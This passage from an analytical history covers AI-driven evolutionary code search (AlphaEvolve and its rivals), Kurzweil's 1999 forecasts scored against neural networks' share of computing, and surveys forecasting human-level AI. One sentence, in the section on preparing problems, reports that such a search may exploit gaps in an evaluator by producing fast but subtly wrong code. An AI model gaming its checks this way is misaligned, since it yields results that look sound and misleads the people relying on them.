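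*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that the record of 604 spheres came from EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents submit solutions and build on one another's work. The submitted solutions resemble the population in an evolutionary algorithm, though no central program selects the parents.

Mathematicians extended the 48-multiplication method within weeks. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) proved that the method doesn't need complex numbers. In September 2026, *The Endless Exam* (2026) still listed AlphaEvolve's figure of 61 multiplications for the 4×4 by 4×5 product.

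The work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power *ω*, so the exponent *ω* matters most for very large matrices. Using the 48-step method repeatedly gives an exponent of log₄ 48 ≈ 2.79, a little better than Strassen's 2.81 but far from the best theoretical methods. In August 2026, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the best upper bound on *ω* from 2.371339 to 2.371177. Gradient descent alone provided about 60% of the gain, and AlphaEvolve's changes to the optimiser provided the rest. In October OpenAI improved on this bound with a faster method, a result outside researchers have since re-proved. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI proved in November that the exponent is exactly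 9/4.

### Comparisons with repeated sampling

A language model can also improve a program without evolution if a user asks it many times and keeps the best answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that one model solved 15.9% of a set of software problems with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared two simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve. In the simpler method, a language model wrote programs independently of one another, and the best was kept. In the other, the model wrote programs in batches and was shown a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, without favouring high scorers. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The table shows results for four of them, and higher is better in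 each.

| Problem | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in batches | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching spheres, 11 dimensions | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing circles in a square | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in batches did so on six. A comparison with AlphaEvolve's figures would not be fair, because AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

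How people posed the problem mattered more than the search method. On one inequality, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and all three other methods improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, the three methods they ran all reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large. Expert advice in the prompt also mattered. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result for circle packing in all three runs with the advice, but in only one without it.

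These results seem to conflict with a test by Novikov and colleagues, in which AlphaEvolve did clearly worse without evolution. But in that test the language model always started from the same initial program, whereas the batch method passed on earlier attempts. Together, the tests suggest that building on earlier attempts helps with some problems, but that carefully selecting the best ones adds less than the designers assumed. The evidence is limited because Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem and spent far less than a large company could.

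A test on business software was more favourable to evolution. In *CodeEvolve* (Singh, 2026), an evolutionary system beat a single request to a language model on five of seven slow functions. But a single request is a much weaker baseline than repeated requests at the same total cost.

### Evolved prompts and agents

The same cycle can improve the instructions given to a language model. AlphaEvolve keeps prompts in a separate store, where a language model rewrites them and they evolve alongside the programs. Novikov and colleagues found that turning this off worsened the results on matrix multiplication.

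Researchers have also evolved AI agents, here meaning programs that decide how to call a language model and combine its answers. Gideoni and colleagues tested such agents on a mathematics competition. The evolved agents were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions used to select them. On the 2025 questions, they all did worse than a simple method that asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. That method lost only about five points, probably because the later questions were harder.

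Luck in the selection could explain the rest. The variation that Gideoni and colleagues report implies that an agent's measured accuracy after three rounds of testing has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If 50 equally good agents are tested, the highest score will on average be about 2.25 standard deviations, or about five points, above that agent's true accuracy. Selection therefore works well for mathematical constructions, which can be scored exactly, but needs expensive repeated testing when scores are noisy.

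### Whether these systems vindicate the old forecasts

Judged by its design, AlphaEvolve can easily be counted as a success for genetic algorithms. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a population of programs, a source of mutations and a fitness function, in a loop that mimics natural selection. Like Holland's method, AlphaEvolve needs only a score to guide its search. It can also, to some extent, carry ideas from one field to another, as Goldberg had hoped, because its language model has learned from the literature of many fields.

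But the source of variation is a neural network trained by gradient descent, whereas Holland expected progress to come mainly from mating, or crossover. AlphaEvolve has no crossover operator, though the model may combine ideas from several programs in its prompt. The fall from millions of samples in FunSearch to thousands in AlphaEvolve suggests that a better language model reduces the need for evolutionary search. Some rival systems don't use a population. In Heidelberg University's *Agentic Algorithm Engineering (AAE)*, coding agents test one explicit hypothesis at a time, and they made an established program for cutting networks 8.9 times as fast without changing its answers.

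It can also be hard to tell whether a system discovered a result or reproduced it from its training data. A laboratory at Old Dominion University reported that AlphaEvolve had rediscovered a mortality formula from the 1990s "with no prior knowledge of that literature". The evolutionary program may have contained none of that literature, but Gemini's training text very probably included it.

AlphaEvolve is therefore evolutionary search in the broad sense, but only loosely a genetic algorithm. Goldberg was partly right about what evolutionary methods would do for companies, but the main advance that made this possible came from neural networks. Koza hoped that faster computers would produce more inventions, and that has also come closer to happening, though much of the extra computing went into training the language models.

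Preparing a problem for evolutionary search is still difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) warned that if the evaluator leaves out something important, the search may exploit the gap, for instance by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. Much business software has no clear measure of quality on which to base an evaluator.

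### The four measures in 2026

Genetic algorithms were already in paid use by 1990. Systems driven by language models came into regular use around 2024, since AlphaEvolve had been running inside Google for more than a year when it was announced, according to VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*. Outside customers got access through a private preview in December 2025. Google opened it to all its cloud customers on July 9, 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

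Sales are unknown. Google's announcement included neither a price nor the amount customers had spent. Sales figures would also leave out free open-source versions, such as OpenEvolve.

Evolutionary search does a large share of the work only in narrow tasks. AlphaEvolve's formula helps to assign computing jobs across all of Google's data centres, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. Klarna, a payments company and outside customer, used it to test nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Another customer, FM Logistic, shortened its warehouse routes by 10.4%. These figures come from Google and its customers, and InfoQ noted that no independent benchmarks accompanied them. Nothing suggests that evolutionary search does more than a small part of the world's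 programming or engineering design.

Few people use these systems directly. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) named 16 outside organisations. The total is certainly higher, but most users need to be able to write both a program and an evaluator. Far more people use the systems indirectly, because anyone whose request runs in a Google data centre may depend on the scheduling formula. However, the evolution took place before the formula was rolled out, as it did with General Electric's turbines.

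## Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Ray Kurzweil made bold forecasts about neural networks and genetic algorithms for specific years. He treated the two methods as a pair, and for 2019 he predicted their share of the world's computing. People who later graded these forecasts gave verdicts ranging from "correct" to "no". They disagreed partly about the facts and partly about whether the word "and" requires a forecast to hold for both methods.

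### What Kurzweil forecast

For 2009, Kurzweil forecast "increasing interest" in massively parallel neural nets, genetic algorithms and related methods. He expected most computing to still be done one step at a time on ordinary computers, with a little parallel processing.

The forecast for 2019 was much stronger. Kurzweil wrote that most of computers' "computes" (the calculations they carry out) would be "devoted to massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". He also expected evolutionary algorithms to be the standard way to wire neural networks.

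He based this partly on brain research. Human genes don't specify every connection in the brain, and he described the brain's growth as a rapid evolutionary process in which connections compete to survive. He expected that scans would reveal how the brain's regions work, and that engineers would copy both the regions and the way they grow.

He also expected a $1,000 computer to perform a trillion calculations per second in 2009 and a $4,000 device to perform 20,000 trillion in 2019. That is a 5,000-fold gain per dollar in ten years, or a doubling about every ten months. Doubling every two years would have given a 32-fold gain. But a forecast about a method's share of computing can come true even if total computing grows much more slowly than expected.

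### Kurzweil's own verdict

Kurzweil (2010) marked the 2009 forecast "Correct" in *How My Predictions Are Faring* and gave three reasons. He wrote that most advanced pattern recognition used algorithms based on chaos or complexity theory. Wolfram Alpha, an online service launched in May 2009, answered factual questions by calculation. Most business computers had two or four processor cores but still got most of their power from fast serial computation.

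The third reason supports what he had said about sequential processing, but the other two barely support the rest of the forecast. Wolfram Alpha computes its answers from structured data, so it is a poor example of either method. The statement about pattern recognition is too broad, since pattern recognition doesn't require a neural network or a genetic algorithm. Kurzweil could have cited Falcon or the cheque readers, which were neural networks in heavy use, but they dated from the 1990s. He also didn't compare two dates, which he needed to do to show that interest was increasing.

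His evidence on sequential processing is also hard to reconcile with another of his verdicts. To show that a $1,000 computer could perform a trillion calculations per second, he counted the graphics card, and cited one that reached 0.9 trillion. A processor core running at two billion operations per second adds very little to that, so most of such a machine's capacity was already parallel, even if its owner seldom used it. Whether sequential processing still dominated in 2009 therefore depends on whether one measures computers' capacity or how they were used.

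Kurzweil divided his forecasts for 2009 into 147 statements and graded them as follows.

| Kurzweil's grade | Statements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 115 | 78% |
| Essentially correct | 12 | 8% |
| Partially correct | 17 | 12% |
| Wrong | 3 | 2% |

The first two rows total 127 statements, which is the basis for Kurzweil's often-repeated accuracy figure of 86%. "Essentially correct" meant that he expected the forecast to come true within a year or two. One of the twelve forecasts in this category was that supercomputers would reach 20,000 trillion calculations per second, but the machine he cited as already running reached only a little over 1,000 trillion. He argued that forecasts made by the decade deserve some leeway, especially when critics had said they were off by a century.

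IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* objected that Kurzweil interpreted his own forecasts too loosely. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010, a claim he could defend by pointing to the small processors embedded in everyday objects. The forecast about "increasing interest" has the same weakness, because almost any new research project could count in its favour.

### What other graders found

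A reviewer who checked the book's forecasts at the start of 2009 credited Kurzweil with predicting the spread of wireless networks and the trillion-calculation computer, but listed many more misses. The misses included dictation replacing the keyboard, computers that recognise their owners' faces, and phones that translate conversations. The reviewer blamed "futurehype" about a few technologies, especially pattern recognition with neural networks, which Kurzweil had expected to be far more advanced by then.

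That was a fair criticism in 2009, but within ten years neural networks were recognising speech on phones and translating queries for hundreds of millions of people. Kurzweil chose the right technology for these tasks but expected it too soon.

In 2013, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a broader test, *Assessing Kurzweil*. He split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a scale from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Of their 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, gave harsher ratings, with 30% on the true side and 57% on the false side.

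The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil* gave Kurzweil two extra years, until the end of 2011. Volunteers were not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt, and they had to ask whether somebody who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it. "Increasing interest" does badly on that test because it doesn't specify how much interest there would be or who would pay for it.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, judged Kurzweil's forecasts surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. Being right about 40% of the time is respectable for specific forecasts ten years ahead, but it is less than half the 86% he claimed.

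In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, with 105 statements and 34 assessors. These forecasts did considerably worse. About half of the 3,078 ratings were "false" and another 15% were "weakly false", while "true" and "weakly true" each made up about 12%.

Dan Luu, a former Google employee who reviewed the records of several futurists, objected to adding up ratings in this way. Luu instead averaged the scores for each statement. Only 3 of the 105 statements had a mean that rounded to "true", and 32 had a mean of at least 4.5, which rounds to "false". So it would be wrong to conclude from the total that half of the statements were clearly false.

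But Luu goes too far in calling the total meaningless. Most of the assessors (24 of 34) rated every statement, and the results were the same to two significant figures without the four who had skipped around, so the total is a reasonable measure of how an average assessor judged an average statement. Means also have a drawback, because a few dissenters can change them a lot. If 29 assessors choose "false" and five choose "true", the mean is (29 × 5 + 5 × 1) / 34 ≈ 4.4, and the statement no longer counts as false.

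All the assessors agreed on only five statements, marking as "false" those about three-dimensional phone calls, artificial touch and similar illusions. The statement about "computes" was not among the five, so at least one assessor who rated it was less certain that it had failed.

Some people have since come to think better of Kurzweil's record on AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with accurate forecasts, especially about AI, but notes that some independent estimates of his accuracy are far below his own figure of 86%. Its example from AI is his forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997. That success is little evidence for his views on neural networks, because the winning machine, IBM's Deep Blue, relied on searching huge numbers of moves.

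### What "and" requires

Luu judged 4 of 59 statements (7%) correct, using a list of Kurzweil's forecasts on Wikipedia. The list reworded the forecast about "computes" to say that neural nets and genetic algorithms would be "in wide use" in 2019. Luu marked this "No" and drew attention to the word "and". A reader who commented on *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 was more generous. The reader wrote that people in 1999 would have dismissed the forecast, even if genetic algorithms were a mistake, and that Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware.

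Luu's reading is correct for Wikipedia's wording. Two things are both in wide use only if each of them is, so the forecast can't be more probable than its less probable half. If *p* is the probability that neural networks succeed and *q* is the probability that genetic algorithms do, then

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

Suppose someone in 1999 gave neural networks a 40% chance of wide use by 2019 and genetic algorithms a 10% chance. The chance that both would be widely used was then at most 10%, while the chance that at least one would be was between 40% and 50%. Kurzweil's forecast was much more likely to fail because it required both methods to come into wide use.

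But Wikipedia's summary changed the logic of what he wrote. If most of a household's spending goes on rent and food, neither has to exceed half, and the statement is still true if food costs almost nothing. In the same way, the original forecast requires only that

*N* + *G* > ½

where *N* is neural networks' share of computing and *G* is the share of genetic algorithms. A large enough *N* can make the forecast true by itself. The original was therefore more demanding than the summary about the amount of computing, but less demanding about genetic algorithms.

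The 2009 forecast is also hard to score because it joins two claims with "although". Readers of Armstrong's first assessment argued about a similar pair of claims, that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer had marked the first claim false and the second true. Kurzweil got half the points when the claims were counted separately, even though the second was almost certain to be true if the first was false.

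How forecasts with several parts are counted can affect the score more than any dispute about technology. If ten forecasts have two parts each and one part of each comes true, the forecaster scores 50% when the parts count separately and 0% when both must be true. In an early trial on ten random forecasts, Armstrong found five at least partly true. A reader who required every part to be basically right put the share of correct forecasts at 10 to 20%.

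It makes sense to score the 2009 forecast separately for neural networks and genetic algorithms, and to give little weight to its safe remark about sequential processing.

### Neural networks' share of computing

Testing the forecast about "computes" requires a denominator, which could be the capacity of the world's computers, the operations they actually perform, or the electricity they use. Nobody measures the first two directly, but round numbers are enough for a rough estimate of each.

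#### Installed capacity

Nvidia's data-centre sales passed $1 billion a year in 2017, so $10 billion is a generous allowance for the chips in use at the end of 2019. At $10,000 each, that is a million chips. A leading chip of the time could perform about 10¹⁴ operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use:

10⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10²⁰ operations per second

The allowance leaves out Google's own chips, but it also includes Nvidia chips that did other work, such as scientific simulation.

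The rest of the world's computers had far more capacity. Kurzweil quoted sales of about 77 million laptops and desktops in the third quarter of 2008. Five years at that rate comes to about 1.5 billion machines. The other inputs to this estimate of capacity are assumptions.

| Computers in 2019 | Number | Operations per second, each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops and desktops | 1.5 billion | 0.5 trillion | 7.5 × 10²⁰ |
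| Smartphones | 3 billion | 0.2 trillion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Ordinary servers | 50 million | 1 trillion | 0.5 × 10²⁰ |
| All three | | | 14 × 10²⁰ |

Neural networks therefore accounted for about 1 / (1 + 14) ≈ 7% of capacity. Counting games consoles would reduce this share further. By Kurzweil's figures, the 33.5 million PlayStation 3 consoles sold by 2010 could together perform 6.7 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two thirds of the amount allowed for all AI chips nine years later, though the console's rated speed was a theoretical peak.

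By 2026 the position had reversed. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $62.3 billion in the quarter ending that January. If each chip, with its share of networking and other equipment, brought in $40,000, Nvidia sold about 1.56 million of them. At 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second each, those chips added about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per second, more than twice the capacity of all the ordinary computers in the table.

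Six such quarters are probably a cautious estimate of the stock in late 2026, since three large customers alone planned to spend about half a trillion dollars that year on equipment of all kinds. They give 1.9 × 10²². Suppose the capacity of everything else had quadrupled since 2019, to 5.6 × 10²¹. The AI chips' share would then be

1.9 × 10²² / (1.9 × 10²² + 5.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 77%

The result doesn't depend much on the factor of four. Ordinary computers would have to be more than 13 times as powerful as in 2019 for the share to fall below half.

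AI chips' share depends on the precision of the arithmetic counted. If the chips are 25 times slower at the more precise arithmetic common in other programs, counting only that kind would reduce their share to about 12%. The higher figure is more relevant here because neural networks use imprecise calculations.

#### Operations performed

Most phones and personal computers are idle nearly all the time, while a company that has paid $40,000 for a chip tries to keep it in use. If AI chips and ordinary servers average 20% of their maximum speed, personal devices might average between 1% and 5%.

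The assumptions most favourable to Kurzweil are that every AI chip in 2019 ran only neural networks and that personal devices used an average of 1% of their capacity. Neural networks would then have performed 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, personal devices 1.35 × 10¹⁹ and ordinary servers 1 × 10¹⁹, so neural networks would have accounted for 46% of the total. If only half of the AI chips' work was on neural networks and personal devices averaged 5% of capacity, the share would have been about 10%. The forecast probably failed on this measure too, but by less than the capacity figures suggest. Under the same assumptions about idle time, neural networks' share in 2026 is more than 90%.

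The count depends heavily on whether it includes the computers that maintain the digital currency Bitcoin. These compete by scrambling data in a fixed way, over and over. At the end of 2019 they made about 10²⁰ attempts per second, each taking at least 2,500 simple steps. That makes 2.5 × 10²³ steps per second, more than 100 times the capacity of all the computers counted above, including the AI chips. By late 2025 they were making about ten times as many attempts per second.

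If these steps count as "computes", neural networks accounted for less than 1% of the total in both years. But nearly all of the steps take place in chips that can do nothing else, and Kurzweil was writing about what computers would be used for. Leaving out such chips is closer to his meaning, though it also favours his forecasts.

#### Electricity

Electricity is the most useful measure of the share of computing resources that goes to a method, because it weights each operation by the energy it uses. A million AI chips drawing 600 watts each, including cooling and the rest of the server, would have used about 5 terawatt-hours in 2019. If data centres used about 200 terawatt-hours that year, and 1.5 billion personal computers ran at 50 watts for four hours a day, together they used about 310 terawatt-hours. On these assumptions, neural networks' share was around 2%.

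For 2026, the same six quarters of sales amount to about 9.4 million chips. Running continuously at two kilowatts each, they would use about 164 terawatt-hours a year. If everything else still used 305 terawatt-hours, the chips' share would be about 35%. It would be lower if ordinary data centres had grown in the meantime, and higher if there were more AI chips than assumed.

| Neural networks' share of | 2019 | 2026 |
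|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 7% | 77% |
| Operations performed, without Bitcoin chips | 10–46% | Over 90% |
| Electricity used by computers | 2% | 35% |

These percentages could easily be quite inaccurate, but the difference between the two years is too large for the assumptions alone to explain. Neural networks had a majority on none of the three measures in 2019 and on two of them by 2026.

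### Scores for each method

Armstrong's scale is suitable for scoring the methods one by one.

| Forecast | Neural networks | Genetic algorithms | The two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest is increasing in 2009 | Weakly true | Cannot decide | Cannot decide |
| In wide use in 2019 (Wikipedia's wording) | True | False | False |
| Majority of "computes" in 2019 | False | False | False |
| Majority of "computes", judged in 2026 | True by capacity and operations | False | True by capacity and operations |

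The first entry for neural networks is more favourable to Kurzweil than Luu's verdict. Luu wrote that interest took off only in 2012, after AlexNet, and that the 2009 forecast would have been untrue even with "or" in place of "and". But in 2009 DARPA started a deep learning programme, Microsoft invited Hinton to work on speech, and Raina and colleagues published their measurements on GPUs. Interest was still small but increasing, and Kurzweil had forecast only that it would increase.

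The evidence on genetic algorithms is harder to interpret. Koza's list of human-competitive results roughly doubled between 2003 and 2010, but the list is cumulative, so it could only grow. NASA's antenna flew in 2006, and engineers continued to use the method. This is evidence that specialists remained active, but not that interest was rising.

Genetic algorithms' share of computing in 2019 was almost certainly tiny. No chipmaker had built a business on them, and even the large experiments that evolved neural networks used most of their computing to run or train the networks. Systems such as AlphaEvolve don't raise the share much in 2026, because most of their computing goes into language models and tests of candidate programs. So the joint forecast eventually came true on two measures almost entirely because of neural networks.

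Capacity probably passed the halfway mark around 2025, six years late on a forecast made twenty years ahead. Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation, in 2029, and has argued that his view of the future will still have been essentially right if this happens in 2033. Six years is somewhat longer than that four-year delay, and much longer than the year or two he allowed in 2010. Some readers of Armstrong's second assessment suggested that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 might mostly come true ten years late, or take twice as long as he expected, whereas this one took about 1.3 times as long.

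The forecast about wiring has been less accurate. If "wiring" means the layout of a network, people still chose most layouts in 2019, although Google and others had evolved some. If it means the strengths of the connections, gradient descent set them in almost every network in practical use. Evolution is still not the standard process for either.

This failure matters when judging the successful forecast, because both came from the same reasoning. Kurzweil expected engineers to learn from brain scans how to design neural networks, and to use evolutionary algorithms to connect them. Instead, companies built larger networks and trained them by backpropagation, using graphics chips and large datasets. By Armstrong's test of profit, someone who believed the forecast in 1999 might have done well by investing in makers of parallel chips, but someone who also believed Kurzweil's reasons might have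 invested in brain scanners and evolutionary software instead.

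## What the record says about forecasting AI

Most people who put a date on the rise of neural networks expected it too early. Forecasts made around 1990 for the next few years missed by about two decades, and Kurzweil's twenty-year forecast by about six years. But a leading specialist of 1995 expected the networks to vanish, and AI researchers surveyed in 2024 put a major mathematical milestone almost three decades too late. The record therefore doesn't support a simple rule such as adding a few years to every forecast.

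### The dated forecasts

The table lists the forecasts in this history that had a date and can be checked against later events. The last column shows the time a development took divided by the time the forecaster allowed.

| Made | Forecast | Due | Met | Error in years | Actual / forecast interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | DARPA study: hardware processes a trillion connections per second | 1994 | By 2012 | 18 | 4.0 |
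| 1991 | Stewart: neural network sales of $1 billion a year | 1995 | By 2017 | 22 | 6.5 |
| 1991 | Market Intelligence Research Corp: almost $10 billion, including fuzzy logic | 1998 | By 2025 | 27 | 4.9 |
| 1992 | Frost and Sullivan: about $1.27 billion | 1996 | By about 2017 | 21 | 6.3 |
| 1994 | Mead: neural networks will not take over in five years | 1999 | Yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1995 | Vapnik: nobody will use large backpropagation networks | 2005 | Not by 2026 | At least 21 | Over 3.1 |
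| 1999 | Kurzweil: interest in neural networks is increasing | 2009 | Yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil: neural networks and genetic algorithms do most computing | 2019 | About 2025 | 6 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil: evolutionary algorithms normally wire neural networks | 2019 | Not by 2026 | At least 7 | Over 1.3 |

"By" a date means no later than that date. Nobody has a reliable world total for sales, so each date is when a single company passed the threshold. The starting point for Market Intelligence Research Corp is 1991, the base year of its figures.

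The date for DARPA's hardware comes from the Google cluster that learned to recognise cats in 2012. It performed about 6.0 × 10¹⁷ operations in three days, or 259,200 seconds, and each connection takes two operations:

6.0 × 10¹⁷ / (259,200 × 2) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹² connections per second

Another machine may have got there sooner.

Several well-known forecasts are missing from the table. Lupo, Goldberg and Koza gave no usable dates. The comparison with a bee had a date but no agreed way to test it. Checking the Commerce Department's forecast that neural networks would perhaps overtake expert systems would require later sales figures for both. Schaffer's forecast about engineering isn't due until about 2050.

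The two forecasts that came true on time were the most cautious. Mead said that something would not happen within five years, and Kurzweil said only that interest would grow.

The ratio in the last column makes long forecasts look better. Stewart allowed four years for something that took up to 26, a ratio of 6.5. If he had named 2011, twenty years ahead, he would have been six years off and his ratio would have been 26 / 20 = 1.3, the same as Kurzweil's. The difference between their ratios therefore comes mainly from how far ahead each man looked.

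### How the measure changes the error

If someone had forecast in 1988 that neural networks would be in wide use by 1998, the size of the error would depend on what "wide use" meant.

| Measure | Year met | Error in years | Actual / forecast interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First paid use | Before 1988 | Already true | None |
| 100 million people affected indirectly | By 1999 | 1 | 1.1 |
| A third of the queries to a major translation service | 2016 | 18 | 2.8 |
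| Sales of $1 billion a year | By 2017 | 19 | 2.9 |
| 100 million direct users | 2023 | 25 | 3.5 |
| Half of the world's computing capacity | About 2025 | 27 | 3.7 |

By the second measure, the optimists of 1988 were good forecasters because of Falcon, a fraud detector that few cardholders had heard of. But Falcon is probably not what Lupo meant by the next major advance in computing.

The same forecast for genetic algorithms would have come true by 1990 if it meant first paid use, since Evolver was on sale by then, but there is no sign that it has come true yet if it meant 100 million direct users. When a forecast doesn't specify a measure, forecasters and critics can later choose whichever one best supports their case.

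### Errors of date, method and scale

Stewart was wrong mainly about the date. Sales of neural network products did reach a billion dollars, but later than forecast.

A forecast that names the wrong method doesn't become right with time. DARPA's advisers expected special neural chips to provide the speed that neural networks needed, but the Google cluster of 2012 used 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Someone who invested in those chips, or in the brain scans and evolutionary algorithms that Kurzweil expected, could have been right about neural networks and still lost money.

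The errors of scale went the other way. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $62.3 billion in the quarter to January 2026 is equivalent to about $249 billion a year, some 250 times what Stewart forecast for the whole market in 1995. Getting there from the $140 million of 1991 takes an average growth rate of

(249,000 / 140)^(1/35) − 1 ≈ 24% a year

This is a little below the 25 to 30% that Kappen and colleagues estimated for Europe in the mid-1990s, and far below Stewart's 63%. The comparison is crude because it compares one company's chip sales with a whole market, ignores inflation and averages over a very uneven history. Still, it suggests that the market researchers overestimated how fast sales would grow and didn't consider how long the growth might last. Their clients wanted to know about the next few years, so the researchers had no reason to look further ahead.

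### Selection

Neural networks are the obvious subject for a history of AI forecasts because they succeeded. Around 1990, fuzzy logic looked at least as promising. One market forecast had its sales growing much faster than those of neural networks, though few people now check how far behind such forecasts it has fallen. Expert systems were already established, and DARPA's advisers expected them to remain so.

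Of the four methods, only neural networks came into use on an enormous scale. The other three became specialist tools or ordinary parts of other products. Someone in 1990 who believed every optimistic forecast would therefore have been wrong about most of the methods, although the forecasters seem right but early if they are judged on neural networks alone.

The same bias affects the opposite lesson, drawn from the researchers who dismissed neural networks in the late 1990s. They look foolish today, but nobody keeps a list of the methods that experts dismissed and that stayed dismissed. Neither story is evidence of how often optimists or sceptics are right in general.

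Averaging the delays of only those forecasts that have come true makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. The others have no exact delay yet. Kurzweil's forecast about wiring is seven years late so far, and the final delay could be ten years or a hundred, or the event may never happen.

The number of independent cases is also very small. The three market forecasts probably extrapolated the same boom, so they count as little more than one. If we leave out the safe forecasts and those about other methods, three cases remain in which somebody expected neural networks to succeed by a certain date: hardware, sales and the share of computing. All three were late. If half of all such forecasts came true on time, three misses out of three would still happen one time in eight. If 80% did, it would happen less than one time in a hundred. So the record is evidence against trusting such forecasts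 as a rule, but it is too small to show whether they are mediocre or terrible.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

A larger collection avoids some of these problems. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with human-like abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range and the stated year if a forecaster gave one with even odds.

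The predicted dates for human-level AI varied widely, and experts often differed by fifty years. But the predictions clustered between 16 and 25 years ahead, a range that included 21 of the 62 by experts (34%) and 13 of the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts (39%). That range is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant but postpones the test until late in their careers. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

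Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the idea because only 12 of 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

They concluded that experts had shown no special skill. The samples are too small to prove that experts and non-experts are equally bad. With 62 predictions from experts and 33 from non-experts, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points. The comparison with failed predictions is also weak because it includes only predictions due by 2012, which leaves out nearly all recent ones.

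The cluster also does not show that any particular forecast in it is wrong. A person who said in 2010 that human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away was predicting it for between 2026 and 2035, which is when many forecasters now expect it.

Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for the poor performance is more useful than the cluster itself. According to research on expertise, people judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts human-level AI does so once or twice and may never find out whether they were right. Readers could have learned something from Stewart's forecast by 1995, but only if somebody had gone back and checked it.

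### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on people who chose to publish a prediction. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

The largest survey is by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives 2047 as the 2023 survey's median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task. The 2022 median was 2060. The forecast for the full automation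 of labour moved further, from 2164 to 2116.

The shift between the two rounds is as large as the effect of wording. Sarma and colleagues noted that asking about the same milestone in a different way can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions in both rounds were nearly identical, so wording doesn't explain this shift. A change in who answered might explain part of it, since AI Impacts invited researchers from six venues in 2023 and two in 2022. But ChatGPT also came out during the 14 months between the rounds.

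The 69-year gap between the two milestones is odd. If machines can do every task better than people, the remaining obstacles to automating all work are cost, law, habit and preference. Many researchers probably answer each question by intuition and don't compare the answers, though they may expect these obstacles to last seven decades.

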